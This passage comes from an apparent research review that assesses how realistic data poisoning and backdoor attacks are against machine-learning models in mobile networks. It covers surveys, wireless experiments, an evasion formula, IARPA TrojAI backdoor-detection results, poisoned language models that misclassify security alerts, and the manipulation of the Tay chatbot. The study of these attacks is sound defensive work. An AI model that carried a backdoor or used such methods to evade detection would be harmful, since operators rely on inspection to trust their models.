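Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly study levels of public data use that are rare in practice, since companies tend to use either a lot of public data or none. But an attack that needs 20% of the data could also work on a company that takes half of its data from public sources, which weakens their argument.

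A better objection is that no single attacker controls all public data. In the study of expired web domains, the domains that $1,000 could buy held less than 1% of each dataset. A poisoning rate of 10–30% is therefore hard to reach in a large web dataset, but it can be easy to reach in a small part of a wireless dataset. In the radio-map example, three false readings were 0.003% of the city's data but 60% of the data for the affected square.

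The survey may also understate how exposed mobile operators are to data poisoning. The largest industries it names are healthcare, cybersecurity and automotive, and most participants worked for companies based in Europe or North America. An operator's engineer could truthfully answer that outsiders have no access to the training data, even though every subscriber's phone contributes to it.

Newer survey evidence is inconclusive. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some recruited at a 2023 conference. Those with a background in security were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, whereas a background in machine learning made no clear difference. But the researchers ran six such comparisons, and the results for security education and work experience (p-values of 0.017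 and 0.035) would not pass the usual correction for six tests, which requires a value below about 0.008.

In a much larger survey, reported in Security Boulevard's *Survey Surfaces Rising Tide of Cyberattacks Involving AI* (2025), 26% of 3,001 security managers in the United States and the United Kingdom said their organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The survey's sponsor, ISMS.online, sells a compliance platform. The figure is also hard to believe because victims can only report poisoning they notice, and well-executed poisoning is difficult to notice. Some managers may have counted any bad data or suspicious output as poisoning.

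### Simulated networks and small datasets

Sanon and colleagues write that the effect of attacks is hard to judge because real-world datasets are lacking and live mobile networks use few learned models. The experiments on wireless poisoning support this. The modulation studies mostly used synthetic signals, the mobility study simulated its commuters, the backdoored slicing controller ran on an emulated network with one phone, and Losada and colleagues tested their O-RAN defence on photographs.

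Photographs are a poor substitute for network data. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, while the controller that ORAN-DEFEND protected took 160 as input. More than half of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey worked with inputs of at most 1,000 numbers. An attacker has less room to hide a trigger in a short list of KPIs than in a photograph.

Simulation can make an attack look stronger or weaker than it would be in a real network. A real channel can weaken a trigger, but real measurements vary more than simulated ones, which makes false values harder to detect. Luo and colleagues' spectrum-sensing experiment is more convincing than most because it used real television signals, though it involved only 20 sensors around one building.

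### Attackers with unusual access

Some experiments give the attacker access that few people would have. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the attacker is a dishonest employee who also has malware on the customer's receiver, and in the Milan traffic test, the attacker uses fake base stations. Lack of access is a bigger obstacle for attackers than the lack of knowledge that Ericsson partly relied on in 3GPP, because all the attacks need some way to get false data or a corrupted model into the system.

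Kumar (2024), in *Security for AI/ML in RAN applications*, a research poster from Nokia and Aalto University, calls training data a major and most vulnerable asset. Kumar plans to identify the possible attackers from the operator's viewpoint, then assess each one's goals, capabilities and knowledge, which is a more useful starting point. A subscriber, for example, can falsify a phone's own reports but cannot change the labels on the operator's recordings. A software vendor can plant a backdoor in a whole controller, but would risk its business if the operator found out. An experiment is probably unrealistic if it assumes an attacker with both the subscriber's anonymity and the vendor's access.

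### Warnings about poisoning, tests of evasion

Some papers that appear to be about poisoning do not test it. Kuzlu, Catak and colleagues (2022), in *The Adversarial Security Mitigations of mmWave Beamforming Prediction Models using Defensive Distillation*, studied a model that chooses the direction of a base station's beam from a short signal sent by the phone. They name model poisoning as a danger of using AI in 6G. Their four attacks, however, are all forms of evasion. The simplest one replaces an input $x$ with

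$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

where $\nabla_x \ell$ shows how the model's error $\ell$ changes with each number in the input, and $\epsilon$ is the size of the change. Each number moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the error.

The evasion results come from simulated channels, which were generated by tracing radio waves through a street crossing and two rooms. In the street simulation, the strongest attack raised the mean squared error to about 0.5, but it used an $\epsilon$ of 0.9. The example inputs in the paper range only from about −0.8 to 0.8, so the attack could change a number by more than its original size. An attacker transmitting over the air would need a great deal of power to make changes that large.

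Kuzlu and colleagues tested two defences. Adversarial training adds altered inputs with correct answers to the training data. Defensive distillation trains a second model to imitate the outputs of the first. In one of the rooms, distillation reduced the error from 0.0068 to 0.0026 under a stronger attack ($\epsilon$ = 0.10), but raised it from 0.0011 to 0.0026 under a weaker one ($\epsilon$ = 0.03).

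According to the abstract, the scheme can also be used when the training data itself is corrupted, but no experiment corrupted the training data. An operator who trusted that claim might rely on a defence that nobody had tested against a backdoor.

The confusion goes back at least to a forerunner of this study, *Adversarial Machine Learning Security Problems for 6G* (Catak, Catak and Moldsvor, 2021). The paper refers to poisoning the beam-prediction model, then explains that the attacker does not change any training examples. The attack required access to the model and raised its error about 40-fold, from 0.00021 to 0.00843.

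Sanon and colleagues try to separate realistic attacks on 6G from unrealistic ones, a distinction operators need. They list data poisoning and backdoors among the threats but rank only evasion methods. They also call attacks that need full access to the model the least practical, yet rate several of them as realistic. Luo Chen, Segura and colleagues are an exception because they studied both poisoning and evasion in a complete O-RAN scenario and looked at the direct effect on users.

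### Why a real attack could be easier

Some of these attackers could become more plausible as networks change. Ericsson's *Securing an Open AI-Driven Mobile Network* describes mobile networks as becoming open and AI-driven at the same time. Open interfaces let more companies supply parts and software, and authentication does not stop an attacker who has compromised one of those suppliers.

Attackers can also poison a system through third-party models, and research on this route matches practice better. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 48.1% of practitioners fine-tuned third-party models, and only 24.3% said they used none.

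Some backdoors also need very little poisoned data, as the language-model experiment with 250 documents showed. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes how poisoning can make a language model misclassify security alerts. An operator that used such a model to sort its alarms could miss the intrusion that the attacker wanted to hide.

### How well inspectors find backdoors

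Backdoors would be less dangerous if buyers could reliably find them by inspecting the finished model. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, started the TrojAI programme to develop such inspections. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models, provided the inspector has similar models to compare. Trigger inversion, the method Neural Cleanse uses, searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

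These results are stronger evidence than most tests of radio defences, because the organisers ran each team's detector on models the team had not seen. The tests covered images, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, but not radio signals. Reese and colleagues report that a detector for one kind of data often fails on another and takes significant work to adapt. Many radio models are small, which should help weight analysis, but an operator would first need a collection of clean and poisoned models of the same type.

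Detectors can also fail on backdoors that work only some of the time. The researchers tested this with two kinds of language model. For models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well on weak backdoors as on strong ones. For large language models, the best detectors from four teams had perfect scores when the triggers worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly as good as guessing. Twelve models are too few for a firm estimate, but the result is worrying for radio, where an attacker can transmit again. If a trigger works 20% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%.

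Detection can also raise false alarms, because a clean model can learn a misleading shortcut, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. An attacker can exploit the shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural Trojans. A modulation classifier that assigns most noisy signals to one modulation has a similar weakness, even if nobody has tampered with it. Finding such a weakness therefore does not prove that the supplier acted dishonestly, but it gives the operator reason to reject the model either way.

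Correctly detecting a backdoor does not guarantee that it can be removed. The programme's methods could make a backdoor less effective, but Reese and colleagues say that removing one completely without harming normal performance is an unsolved problem. They recommend a combination of checking where data and models come from, filtering live inputs, and continued monitoring.

### The record of real incidents

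There appears to be no public record of anyone poisoning a learned model in an operating mobile network. NIST's list of incidents contains no such case. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, presents four prominent cases, none of them in a mobile network:

- Users of Microsoft's Tay chatbot made it produce abusive messages in 2016.
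- Researchers showed in 2023 how to poison Wikipedia copies and the LAION image list.
- The Pravda network, which is linked to Russia, placed manipulated content where language models may later learn from it.
- A 2018 research study poisoned data for a model that sets doses of the drug warfarin.

Hershkovitz groups these as real-world cases, but the second and fourth were research.

Reports of "AI attacks" on telecom companies usually concern attacks that use AI as a tool, rather than attacks on the operators' own models. For example, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks on Telecoms Surge* (2024), an entry in its incident monitor based on a Nokia report, describes criminals who use generative AI and automation to flood operators' networks with traffic and to break into them. Criminals who can already cause outages this way have less reason to attempt a slow and uncertain poisoning attack.

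The lack of known cases is some evidence that poisoning of mobile networks is not common. It is only weak evidence that poisoning has never happened, because a case becomes public only if the operator notices the attack, traces it to the training data and discloses it. If, for example, one incident in twenty became public, the chance of hearing about none of ten incidents would be $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. With fifty incidents, it would be about 8%.

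No one knows what share of incidents becomes public, and many organisations struggle to recognise even attacks that are more conspicuous than poisoning. ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit* reports on a February 2026 survey of 681 professionals in fields such as IT audit and cybersecurity. The survey asked about attacks carried out with AI, which are more likely to leave an obvious trace. An operator whose traffic forecasts slowly got worse might be unable to find out why unless it had kept the old training data and a record of its sources.
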